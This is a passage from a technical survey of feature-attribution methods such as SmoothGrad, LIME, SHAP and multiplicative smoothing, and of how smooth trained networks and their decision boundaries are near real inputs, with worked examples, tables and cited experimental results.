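All k features keep their values with probability 1/(1 + e^(−c))^k, and the formula then returns the original score. Restricting an average of squared errors to cases with at least that probability can multiply the average by at most the inverse of that probability, which is where the factor comes from. For five features, the factor is 32 when c = 0, where all inputs are equally likely, and about 1.3 when c = 3. The guarantee gets tighter as the altered inputs concentrate around the original, but it covers only averages, which adversarial inputs could be far too rare to affect.

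### Four definitions of smoothness

The most common definition limits how fast the score can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L over a region if, for every pair of inputs x and x′ in it,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

and no smaller number would do. This keeps the score at an untested input within L times the distance of the score at a tested one. It does not make the gradient a good forecast. The score and the forecast can each change by L·‖h‖ when the input changes by h, possibly in opposite directions, so the forecast can be wrong by up to 2L·‖h‖. That is twice the largest change the limit allows.

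A second definition limits how fast the gradient can change:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ M·‖x − x′‖

Here the gradient does support a forecast. The true change in the score is the sum of the slopes along the path from x to x + h. After a fraction t of the path, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most M·t·‖h‖, which adds an error of at most M·t·‖h‖² per unit of t. Summing over t from 0 to 1 gives the Taylor error bound:

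|f(x + h) − f(x) − h·∇f(x)| ≤ (M/2)·‖h‖²

Halving the change divides the largest possible error by four. For the small model x1 + x1·x2, M is 1. Moving from (1, 1) to the baseline gives ‖h‖² = 2, so the bound is 1, which is also the gradient's actual error for this change.

Both definitions fail if a single pair of inputs breaks the rule. Probabilistic Lipschitzness allows exceptions. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, define it for two inputs drawn from the data:

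P(|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − α

Among pairs of inputs no further apart than r, the function's output may change faster than L allows for at most a fraction α. When α = 0, the definition is the ordinary one, applied only to nearby inputs. Khan and colleagues chose this definition partly because they can estimate it from data, and they use it to derive guarantees that explanations are stable.

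The fourth definition concerns the decision boundary instead of the score. A boundary is smooth if its direction changes slowly from point to point, so it is nearly flat over short distances. Curvature measures how quickly the direction changes, and is zero for a plane and 1/R for a sphere of radius R. This kind of smoothness matters for counterfactuals and adversarial perturbations, which depend on where the boundary lies.

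Three functions are enough to distinguish the four definitions. Each takes two features, both uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The boundary is where the score is zero for the first two functions and at the jump for the third.

| Function | Lipschitz | Limited change of gradient | Probabilistically Lipschitz | Smooth boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x1, x2) | Yes, L = 1 | No, the gradient jumps where x1 = x2 | Yes | No, it has a corner |
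| x1·x2 | Yes, L = √2 | Yes, M = 1 | Yes | No, it is a cross |
| 1 if x1 > 0, otherwise 0 | No | No | Yes, with about 0.2% exceptions at r = 0.01 | Yes, it is a straight line |

The first row resembles many real networks. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) point out in *Regional Explanations* that networks built from units such as max(0, x) divide the input space into regions and are linear within each one. Such a network has a Lipschitz constant, but its gradient can jump at the edge of a region. Inside a region, the Taylor bound holds with M = 0, so the gradient predicts changes in the output exactly. Across an edge, there may be no finite M. How far the gradient remains useful then depends on the sizes of the regions and the jumps, which have to be measured in trained networks.

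### One function with two slopes

A function can also be smooth by every definition and still have a misleading gradient. Consider

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

The sine term never moves the score by more than 0.01, so a graph of f looks like a straight line with slope 1. But the derivative is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which runs from −9 to 11 and back every 0.0063 units. The Lipschitz constant is 11. M is also finite, but at 10,000 it is so large that the Taylor bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only for changes in x smaller than about 0.0014.

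Averaging the slope over random noise removes the ripples. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average slope is

1 + 10·cos(1000x)·e^(−(1000σ)²/2)

With σ = 0.005, the exponential is about 0.000004, so the average lies between 0.99996 and 1.00004 at every x. With σ = 0.001, the average can still be as high as 7.1. The noise has to be about as wide as the ripples to cancel them.

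To see whether 11 or 1 is the better value for the slope, suppose x is an applicant's income in units of £100,000, f is a credit score, and the applicant is at one of the steepest points. The table compares the actual change in score after a raise with the change predicted from each slope.

| Raise | True change in score | Forecast with slope 11 | Forecast with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
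| £100 | 0.0094 | 0.0110 | 0.0010 |
| £1,000 | 0.0046 | 0.1100 | 0.0100 |
| £10,000 | 0.0949 | 1.1000 | 0.1000 |

The gradient gives the better forecast for changes below about £190, and the averaged slope does for larger ones. Both describe f correctly, and which one is faithful depends on the size of change the user cares about. An applicant considering a new job would learn more from the slope of 1.

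The ripples sometimes matter, though. Suppose the lender approves applicants whose score reaches a threshold, and the score first equals that threshold at the bottom of this stretch of ripples. The score can then cross the threshold five times within an income range of about £1,140. If the threshold equals the score at one of the steepest points, an applicant is approved with an income £100 above that point, refused at £450 above it, and approved again at £600 above it. An explanation with a slope of 1 leaves out the ripples, which an applicant needs to know about to tell whether a small correction to the application could change the decision.

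### When SmoothGrad and LIME agree

Averaging gradients in this way is an established explanation method called SmoothGrad. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and returns the mean. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari et al., 2021) proves that C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME, converges to the same explanation as SmoothGrad, even though LIME uses no gradients and instead fits a linear surrogate to scores.

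C-LIME also perturbs the input with Gaussian noise, instead of masking parts of it, and fits an ordinary linear regression with no weights and no penalty on large coefficients. Let a be a noisy copy of the input x. With unlimited samples, both methods return

w = cov(a, f(a))/σ²

where the covariance measures how strongly each feature and the score vary together. The derivation has two parts:

1. C-LIME chooses w and a constant b to minimise the average of (w·a + b − f(a))². At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b is zero, so b equals the average score minus w·x. Substituting this into the condition for w gives σ²·w = cov(a, f(a)).
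2. SmoothGrad returns the average of ∇f(a). A result called Stein's lemma states that, for Gaussian noise, cov(a, f(a)) equals σ² times the average gradient. In one dimension it follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the Gaussian density p(a) is −(a − x)·p(a)/σ².

For the sine example with σ = 0.005, C-LIME would therefore also return almost exactly 1, without computing any derivatives.

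Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but the second step of the proof requires a function without jumps. If the function jumps from 0 to 1 exactly at the input, the gradient is zero at almost every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad returns 0, but C-LIME fits a rising line with slope 0.4/σ. The equivalence between the two methods therefore depends on smoothness. It can fail badly for decision trees, whose output changes only in jumps.

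The theorem describes the limit of many samples, and Agarwal and colleagues also bound how many are enough. For SmoothGrad to come within ε of its limit with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to have

n ≥ C·(G/ε)²·ln(d/δ)

where d is the number of features, G is the largest size of the gradient and C is a fixed constant that they do not specify. The bound for C-LIME, with scores between −1 and 1, is

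n ≥ C·d·ln(d/δ)/min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²

C-LIME's bound has an additional factor of d, which makes sense since each gradient contains d numbers and each score is a single number. For a fixed input, the bound also grows as fast as 1/σ⁶ when the noise becomes very small.

These bounds were very pessimistic in experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, who used small networks on three datasets with 2, 11 and 15 features. The two explanations were already close after about 100 perturbations. On the one dataset for which the main paper reports the comparison, smaller noise made the methods converge faster, contrary to the bound. They suspect this is because their proof has to cover the worst case. Tests with so few features cannot establish that 100 perturbations would also be enough for images.

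### Explanations as approximations

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju extend this result to eight methods. They describe each method as finding the linear function that best approximates the model over a neighbourhood, which is a distribution of altered inputs around the original. The methods differ only in which neighbourhood they use and in whether the linear function has to match the model's scores or its slopes.

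| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear function matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise of a chosen width | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise of a chosen width | Scores |
| Integrated gradients | The straight path from zero to the input | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The end of that path nearest the input | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Scores |
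| LIME | Masks, with more weight near the full input | Scores |
| KernelSHAP, the linear-fit form of SHAP | Masks with Shapley weights | Scores |

On this view, two methods disagree because they approximate the model in different places. Han and colleagues prove that however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least D. Here D is the smallest worst-case error that any linear function could achieve over all inputs. They call this result a no-free-lunch theorem. The proof finds the input where the explanation's error is largest and builds a neighbourhood that includes it.

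The theorem is correct but fairly weak, because the second neighbourhood may be very far from the first. Assuming smoothness puts a lower bound on that distance. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most M, the Taylor bound implies that a gradient explanation cannot be wrong by D until the input has moved by at least √(2D/M). The theorem therefore doesn't matter to a user who only cares about smaller changes.

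Han and colleagues also propose choosing among methods by testing whether the explanation recovers the model when the model is itself linear. For continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, while the other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three for continuous data and masking methods for yes-or-no features. However, like the earlier comparison of SHAP with the weights of logistic regression, this test favours methods that find the model's weights over methods that answer a different question.

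The objection to masks is more convincing for oscillating functions. For sin(πx) at x = 1, with zero as the baseline, the score is 0 whether the feature is present or absent. Any method that uses only those two inputs, however often it queries them, gives the feature no credit, although the slope at x = 1 is −π.

Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of life expectancy, which a network with three hidden layers made from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features that each method had ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they replaced the features with zero, the five methods that return weight times value did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. As with infidelity, which explanations did best depended largely on the choice of perturbations.

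### How large the neighbourhood should be

Many people use LIME and SHAP as local explanations, but neither necessarily describes how a model responds to small changes in its input. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* with a function that equals 2·x2² when x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise. With x2 = 2, the score jumps from −4 to 8 as x1 passes zero. SHAP and the version of LIME for tables give x1 a constant attribution on each side of the jump, though one might expect x1 to matter less the further it is from zero.

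SHAP has this problem because it replaces missing features with values from the whole population. LIME's weights do not solve it, because its version for tabular data measures closeness by how many features match the original input. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues note that, for the input (1, 1, 1), LIME can give more weight to (1, 1, 10000), which matches two features, than to (1, 2, 2), which matches one.

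Neighbourhood SHAP, an alternative to ordinary SHAP, draws replacement values mainly from data points close to the input. The user chooses a bandwidth that determines how close. With a very large bandwidth, the method becomes ordinary SHAP. As the bandwidth shrinks to zero, so does every attribution, because the replacement values become the same as the originals. C-LIME instead approaches the gradient in this limit, because it measures change in the score per unit of change in the input.

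The bandwidth can even reverse the sign of an attribution. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a prediction of daily bicycle rentals for a hot day, with a temperature of 0.82 on a scale where the median was 0.50. Ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution, but Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it a negative one. The correlation between temperature and rentals was +0.47 across all days, but −0.08 among days within 0.05 of this temperature. Rentals are higher on warm days than on cold ones and may fall slightly on very hot days, though a correlation of −0.08 is weak evidence of that fall. The example still shows that whether temperature raised the prediction can depend on which days are used for comparison.

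In tests on four datasets, explanations with smaller bandwidths predicted the model's output better within small neighbourhoods. The advantage was smaller for datasets with more features, where distance is a less reliable measure of similarity. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths, which requires no further runs of the model because only the weights change.

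A small neighbourhood also isn't enough if the function jumps inside it. In the same example, the score falls as x2 grows whenever x1 is negative. But when x1 was between −0.4 and 0, an ordinary linear fit gave x2 a positive attribution, because the neighbourhood included points on the other side of the jump, where the effect of x2 is positive and twice as large.

Amoukou and Brunel make a similar complaint about Shapley values. They consider a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. Even when an input has a negative feature 6, features 3 and 4 can receive credit, because the calculation sometimes replaces feature 6 with a positive value. If feature 6 is positive for half the population, feature 3 receives a quarter of its weight times its difference from the mean. Amoukou and Brunel regard this as an error, and it is one if the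 question is only about inputs with a negative feature 6. But feature 3 does help to explain how the input compares with the whole population.

#### Small neighbourhoods and wasted samples

Shrinking LIME's neighbourhood by changing its weights can leave the samples with almost no influence on the fit, so that a penalty pulling the coefficients toward zero dominates. *GLIME*, by Tan, Tian and Li, analyses this problem for images, where σ is 0.25 by default. LIME removes each patch with probability one-half, so a typical altered image has lost half its patches. With 20 patches, the paper's formula gives such an image a weight of about 10^−70. Even an image missing one patch has a weight of about 10^−7, and only about 2 in 100,000 samples are missing one patch or none.

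In tests on photographs, two runs of LIME that differed only in their random samples agreed poorly on the most important patches. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the overlap between their top 20 patches was about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. The linear surrogate also explained almost none of the variation in the scores.

Tan and colleagues propose sampling close to the input. One version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and gives every sample equal weight. Its explanations converge to the same limit as LIME's as the number of samples grows, and they were stable with 200 to 400 samples.

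At the default setting, that stability may be weak evidence for the method. Their formula implies that a given patch is missing from about one in nine million samples. For an image with 40 patches, the chance that 400 samples include even one missing patch is about 0.2%. If the experiment followed the formula, nearly every run used only copies of the original photograph, which always agree with each other and contain no information about which patches matter. The improvement at larger values of σ is better evidence.

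Another version adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image. Its explanations were most accurate within neighbourhoods whose radius was larger than σ, probably because adding independent noise to each of an image's d numbers moves the image a total distance of about σ·√d. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, that is about 388 times σ. A user who sets σ to the size of change that matters could therefore get an explanation of much larger changes.

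#### What a small neighbourhood covers

A neighbourhood that is small enough for an accurate linear explanation may contain hardly any real data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study whether outsiders could check a company's explanations if they saw only the decisions and explanations that a sample of people had received. The number of people needed grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of the population that any explanation covers, because checking an explanation's accuracy requires several people inside its region.

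Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show how small λ can be even when the decision boundary is smooth. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres with almost equal radii. Points on the middle sphere belong to one class and points on the inner and outer spheres to the other, so the boundary can be two perfect spheres. Any linear explanation of an input on the outer sphere covers some ball around that input. Either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features.

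With ten features, that is one person in 19,683. With 100 features, it is less than one in 10^47. The boundary curves gently, but the layers of data are so close together that a flat approximation soon reaches the wrong layer. An investigator who can query the model freely could test the explanation on artificial inputs inside the ball instead of waiting for real people to fall there. The explanation might well pass and still apply to nobody except the person who received it.

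## How smooth trained networks are around real inputs

Some researchers have measured how far from real inputs a trained network's gradient stays valid. Others have measured how far the decision boundary is from those inputs and how sharply it bends. Almost all of this work uses image classifiers, many of them small.

### Exactly linear pieces

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. ReLUs divide a network's input space into regions where the network is linear, so its gradient changes only where some unit's z crosses zero.

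The nearest point where a unit's z reaches zero is |z|/‖∇z‖ away from the input, and the smallest such distance over all units is the distance to the edge of the input's linear region. For example, at the input (1, 1), a unit with z = 2·x1 − x2 has z = 1 and a gradient of length √5, so its z reaches zero about 0.45 away.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, computed this distance for 10,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their four-layer network classified 98% of the images correctly. No two images shared a region. The median distance to the edge was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, erasing one white pixel moves the image by 1, over 1,600 times the median distance. For the median image, changing a particular pixel by 0.0053 is enough to reach an edge,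 which is less than two steps on the usual 255-step scale. The gradient is therefore exactly right only for changes much smaller than those explanations normally use.

Larger networks have smaller regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained several fully connected networks on MNIST and found that the average distance to the edge of a region stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of units. That is 0.002 to 0.008 for a network with 192 units. If this held for a million units, the distance would be around a millionth, but the networks they trained were far smaller.

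A network can have far more regions than trained networks usually do. Hanin and Rolnick describe a network with 3n + 4 units whose output is a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, so 64 units are enough for about a million teeth. No practical number of queries would reveal the shape of such a function. But slight random changes to the weights destroy most of the teeth, and ordinary training did not produce a similar function. Along a line from the origin through a training image, the number of regions stayed close to the number of units.

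Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of input features, however large the network is. For MNIST the limit is 1,568. In their experiments, regions containing data tended to have more neighbours than regions without data, so real inputs do not seem to lie in unusually simple regions.

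### How far the gradient remains useful

A gradient can still be useful after the input leaves its region, because the size of the regions matters less than how much the gradient changes between them. Suppose a network with one input approximates x² between 0 and 1 using 1,000 straight pieces. Each piece is 0.001 wide, and the slope rises by only 0.002 from one piece to the next. At x = 0.5 the slope is about 1, so extrapolating from it gives a rise of 0.10 when x increases by 0.1. The true rise is 0.11, even though the input has crossed about 100 boundaries between pieces.

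The usual test measures the gradient's prediction error, which the Taylor bound limits. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) applies this test to the loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training reduces. The loss was closer to linear around the data when adversarial training used stronger attacks.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, ran a similar test on the last hidden layer of a seven-layer network, using CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes). After adversarial training, the linear forecast was good for changes up to the size of the attacks used in training, even in adversarial directions. The normally trained network was much less linear.

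Roth and colleagues also added noise to inputs and counted how many units stayed on the same side of zero. Adversarial training increased this number around test photographs, but not around inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. A network that is smooth around photographs may therefore be much less smooth around the unusual images that some explanation methods create.

Smoothness also varies from one photograph to another. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports the error of the linear forecast for 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Training for robustness reduced the average error about a hundredfold. But even in the adversarially trained network, the error varied widely between photographs, with one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale equal to a factor of 30. A network's average error is therefore a poor guide to whether its gradient can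 be trusted for a particular photograph.

The length of training may also matter. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) reports that Humayun and colleagues found that linear regions move away from the data and towards the decision boundary late in training. Gradients would then be more reliable around ordinary inputs and less reliable near the boundary, where counterfactual explanations end.

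These region sizes do not carry over directly to current language models, which are not made of linear pieces. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether the derivatives at one input could reproduce the output there, using models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The ordinary derivatives could not, but a modified version that treats some of the model's internal quantities as constants reproduced the output to about one part in a million. Those quantities change with the input, so this result does not show that the model responds linearly to perturbations.

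### Random directions and the worst direction

For a classifier, the distance to the decision boundary depends heavily on the direction of the perturbation. Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is a distance r away. The squares of a random unit vector's d components add up to 1, so its component towards the boundary is typically about 1/√d. A step in a random direction must therefore be around r·√d long to reach the boundary. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 388 times the shortest distance.

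Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general version. If an attacker can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the distance is about r·√(d/m). The result also holds for a curved boundary if its curvature times r is at most roughly 0.2·m/d.

The formula was tested on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images for each. For subspaces with one-hundredth of the dimensions, it predicts ten times the shortest distance, and the measured averages were 4% to 10% above that. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (2023) found that attacks on a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, also became harder as the subspace available to them shrank.

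Fawzi and colleagues concluded that the boundaries of these networks have little curvature. Because curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, they inferred this from the accuracy of the formula and from two-dimensional slices, each containing one random direction. A boundary that curves sharply in only a few of its many directions could produce the same results.

### Fifty directions around each image

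Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the directions in which the boundary is closest. They studied a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70, each with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They used 100 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly.

For each image, Paiton and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the smallest valid change that altered the predicted class. They then searched for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, then for one perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50 directions. To examine the space between these directions, they drew 100 random directions from the subspace spanned by the first n, for increasing n, and located the decision boundary along each by binary search.

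The table shows how many of the 100 images the ResNet-50 still put in the same class after a change of a given length in the first or tenth direction. The counts come from accuracies that Paiton and colleagues scaled by each network's accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a length of 0.25 corresponds to changing each colour value by about one step on the 255-step scale.

| Length of change | Normal training, direction 1 | Normal training, direction 10 | Adversarial training, direction 1 | Adversarial training, direction 10 |
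|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

In the closest direction, the boundary was typically a little over 0.1 away after normal training and between 0.5 and 1 away after adversarial training. According to the paper's abstract, distances "reduce" after adversarial training, but the measured distances clearly increased.

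The distance grew smoothly and slowly with each added direction, mostly over the first few. In the normally trained network, the perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. The boundary was usually close between the chosen directions too, but sometimes it was much farther away.

For that last result, Paiton and colleagues excluded many random directions because they left the permitted range of pixel values before reaching the boundary. The remaining directions made up as little as 40% of the sample for the normally trained network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The exclusions probably make the average distance too low, because a distant boundary is more likely to be out of range.

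The search is also greedy. At each step it picks the best direction given the earlier ones, which it never revises, so a different set of directions might have been closer overall. The 50 directions are a small part of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

Even so, the 50 directions that the search found mean the boundary must bend, unless imprecision in the search or the limits on pixel values account for all but nine of them. If the boundary were a single flat surface, only one direction would reach it, because every direction perpendicular to the shortest path runs parallel to the surface. Nine flat surfaces, one for each wrong class, would allow at most nine directions.

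#### Where the boundary bends

Paiton and colleagues measured the bending directly. Near any of its points, a smooth boundary departs from a flat surface by about

½·(κ1·u1² + κ2·u2² + …)

where u1, u2 and so on are the distances moved along perpendicular directions in that surface. The numbers κ1, κ2 and so on are the principal curvatures. For CIFAR-10 there are 3,071 of them at each point. Paiton and colleagues computed them from the second derivatives of the difference between two logits, and also calculated the curvature within chosen subspaces.

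The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero inside each linear region and do not exist at the boundaries between regions. The experiment therefore used ResNet-50 networks trained with a smooth alternative to the ReLU, which had little effect on accuracy. It covered 50 images, with ten adversarial directions for each.

Most of the boundary was close to flat, but it curved much more within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, so the boundary bent towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training flattened the boundary more in adversarial subspaces than in random ones.

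The two architectures gave similar results, while the training method made a large difference. Both are residual networks for very small photographs, so large photographs or other kinds of network may give different numbers. The WideResNet curvature check used only ten images, and there was only one trained copy of each CIFAR-10 network. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of images, partly because many pixels are already at the limits of their range.

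### Earlier accounts of the boundary

The smooth growth in distance is evidence against both the early description of adversarial examples as isolated pockets and a later proposal that attributed them to sharp protrusions of the boundary. Adversarial examples can still be rare among random perturbations, as Szegedy and colleagues believed, because a 50-dimensional subspace occupies a negligible part of a 3,072-dimensional space.

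*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) argued that decision boundaries can become exponentially more curved as networks get deeper. It analyzed networks with random weights, so measurements on two trained architectures do not refute it, but they suggest that a deep network can have a mostly flat boundary after training.

Paiton and colleagues also criticise the curvature formula in that paper because it gave errors on spheres, whose curvature is known. This objection seems overstated. For a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, they report an average error of 1/(n·r). A formula that returned all n − 1 curvatures correctly and added one spurious zero would have exactly this error, and the extra zero would hardly matter with thousands of dimensions.

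Two papers from 2017 anticipated the new results more closely. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* found that most principal curvatures of the decision boundary near natural images are approximately zero, with a few strongly curved directions. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* argued that a flat boundary cannot fully explain why a single perturbation can change a network's decisions on many images. The new measurements support the picture of a mostly flat boundary with a few curved directions. They do not show whether different images share those directions, as the first paper reported, because Paiton and colleagues searched around each image separately.

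### What random samples miss

SmoothGrad and C-LIME perturb an input with random noise, which rarely points in the curved directions. Suppose ten of a boundary's 3,071 principal curvatures equal κ and the rest are zero. Over a step of length ρ along one of the curved directions, the boundary departs from its tangent plane by ½·κ·ρ². For an equally long random step, the average departure is about 307 times smaller, because on average only 10/3,071 of the squared length falls in the curved directions. If some of the ten were negative, they would partly cancel the others and reduce the average further.

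The same arithmetic applies to the model score, with the score's second derivatives in place of the boundary's curvatures. A linear surrogate can therefore fit thousands of noisy samples almost perfectly and still fail badly for an adversarial change of the same length. The good fit is evidence about how the network responds to random noise, such as camera sensor noise, but not evidence that every small change has a predictable effect.

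Random samples can still reveal some kinds of roughness. Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient of an 18-layer network changed near photographs from the Caltech-256 dataset. The median across photographs was 1,118 for the largest change they found around each one and 777 for the average change at random points nearby. A user who recomputes the gradient at a few noisy copies of an input could therefore detect much of this instability.

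Counterfactuals and adversarial perturbations have a different problem, because their search finds the closest parts of the decision boundary. In the normally trained ResNet-50, a change of length 0.25 altered the class of 98 of the 100 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. These changes are perpendicular, so they share no overall pattern, yet they are almost equally effective. An explanation that presents only the smallest change leaves out many others of nearly the same size that would also have altered the decision.

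## Smoothness when words or image patches are removed

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP usually remove whole words or image patches. There is no halfway point between a sentence with a word and the same sentence without it, so gradients and curvature do not apply to such changes. With n features, each present or absent, there are 2^n masks, which correspond to the corners of an n-dimensional cube. The distance between two masks is the number of features on which they differ, so the smallest step removes or restores one feature.

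Smoothness over masks can mean that features interact weakly, so that removing one changes the output by about the same amount whatever else is present. Linear surrogates depend on this property. Smoothness can also mean that the output rarely changes when one more feature is removed, which is the property that stability guarantees depend on. A function can have either property without the other.

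### Single features, pairs and higher terms

Any score over masks is a sum of single-feature terms, pairwise terms and higher terms. For three features, it is

s(z) = c + a1·z1 + a2·z2 + a3·z3 + b12·z1·z2 + b13·z1·z3 + b23·z2·z3 + d·z1·z2·z3

where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The order of a term is the number of features in it. The constant c is the score with everything removed. The score with only feature 1 present, minus c, is a1. The score with features 1 and 2 present, minus c, a1 and a2, is b12, and so on.

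Every function has an expansion like this, so writing one down requires no assumptions. The smoothness assumption is that most of the coefficients are close to zero, especially those of high order. Without it, an investigator has too many coefficients to estimate, because an expansion over 100 features has about 79 million terms of order five or less.

Suppose a score is 1 if two words are both present and 0 otherwise. This is the logical AND, or z1·z2, where each z is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is removed. The linear surrogate that best fits all four masks is −0.25 + 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2, which misses each true score by 0.25. R², a common measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the score that the surrogate reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that always returns the average score. Here the score's variance is 0.1875 and the surrogate's average squared error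 is 0.0625, so R² is 1 − 0.0625/0.1875 = 2/3.

A parity function is a much worse case. Suppose the score is 1 if an odd number of three particular words are present, and 0 otherwise. Removing any one word when all three are present changes the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each word an attribution of 1. In a linear fit to all eight masks, however, every coefficient is zero and R² is 0, because the average score is 1/2 both with and without each word. Each word's Shapley value is 1/3, the average of the changes from adding it first (+1), second (−1) and third (+1). More queries would not help the linear fit, which already uses every possible mask.

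Exact parities are probably rare in ordinary text, but double negatives are close to parities. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the sentence from positive to negative, but masking "fails" as well would probably leave it mildly positive.

Some methods use the Fourier expansion instead, in which the term for a set of features is +1 if an even number of them are present and −1 if an odd number are. The three-word parity needs only one Fourier term besides the constant, compared with seven terms in the expansion above. The AND needs three Fourier terms and a constant, compared with one product in the expansion above. The number of terms therefore depends on the expansion, but the highest order is the same in both.

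The table compares four functions over all masks. Its last column shows the average number of words that would change the output if removed or restored individually.

| The output is 1 if | Highest order | R² of the best linear fit | Words that would change the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular word is present | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Two particular words are both present | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Ten particular words are all present | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
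| An odd number of three words are present | 3 | 0.00 | 3 |

The output of the ten-word AND rarely changes, yet a linear surrogate explains only 1% of its variation. Removing any one of the ten words from the full input changes the output, but an investigator who samples masks at random could easily miss this, because only one mask in 1,024 keeps all ten words.

### Guaranteeing stability by random masking

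Abrupt changes also occur in real networks. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example from a Vision Transformer, a network that processes images as patches. The network recognised a goldfish from the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest, but classified the image as an axolotl after one more patch was restored.

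An explanation is called stable if adding more features to the selected ones never changes the predicted class. Checking this directly is impractical. If an explanation keeps 16 of 64 image patches, there are 2^48 ways to add others, or about 281 trillion.

Multiplicative smoothing (MuS) avoids the search by changing the model. For each input, it hides features at random, keeping each one with probability λ, and averages the original model's class probabilities over these masked inputs. Xue and colleagues prove that adding or removing one feature changes each averaged probability by at most λ, whatever the original model. The feature matters only when the random mask keeps it, which happens with probability λ, and the original probability can then change by at most 1. The smoothed model therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most λ over masks.

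Each added feature can lower the probability of the top class by λ and raise that of the runner-up by λ. The predicted class therefore cannot change within a certified radius of

r = (p1 − p2)/(2λ)

features, where p1 and p2 are the smoothed model's two highest class probabilities for the explanation alone. If λ = 1/8 and the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1, the radius is 2.4, so no two additional patches can change the class. The same formula, with the probabilities for the full image, limits how many unselected patches one can remove from it.

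Computing the average exactly would normally require all 2^n possible masks. But the proof only requires each feature to survive with probability λ, and the features need not survive independently. Xue and colleagues therefore construct a set of 64 masks that gives the exact average.

The guarantee covers only small changes. The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so the radius is at most 1/(2λ), which is one patch for λ = 1/2 and four for λ = 1/8. A smaller λ raises this limit but gives the network fewer patches. If the explanation keeps 16 patches and λ = 1/8, the network receives two of them at a time on average.

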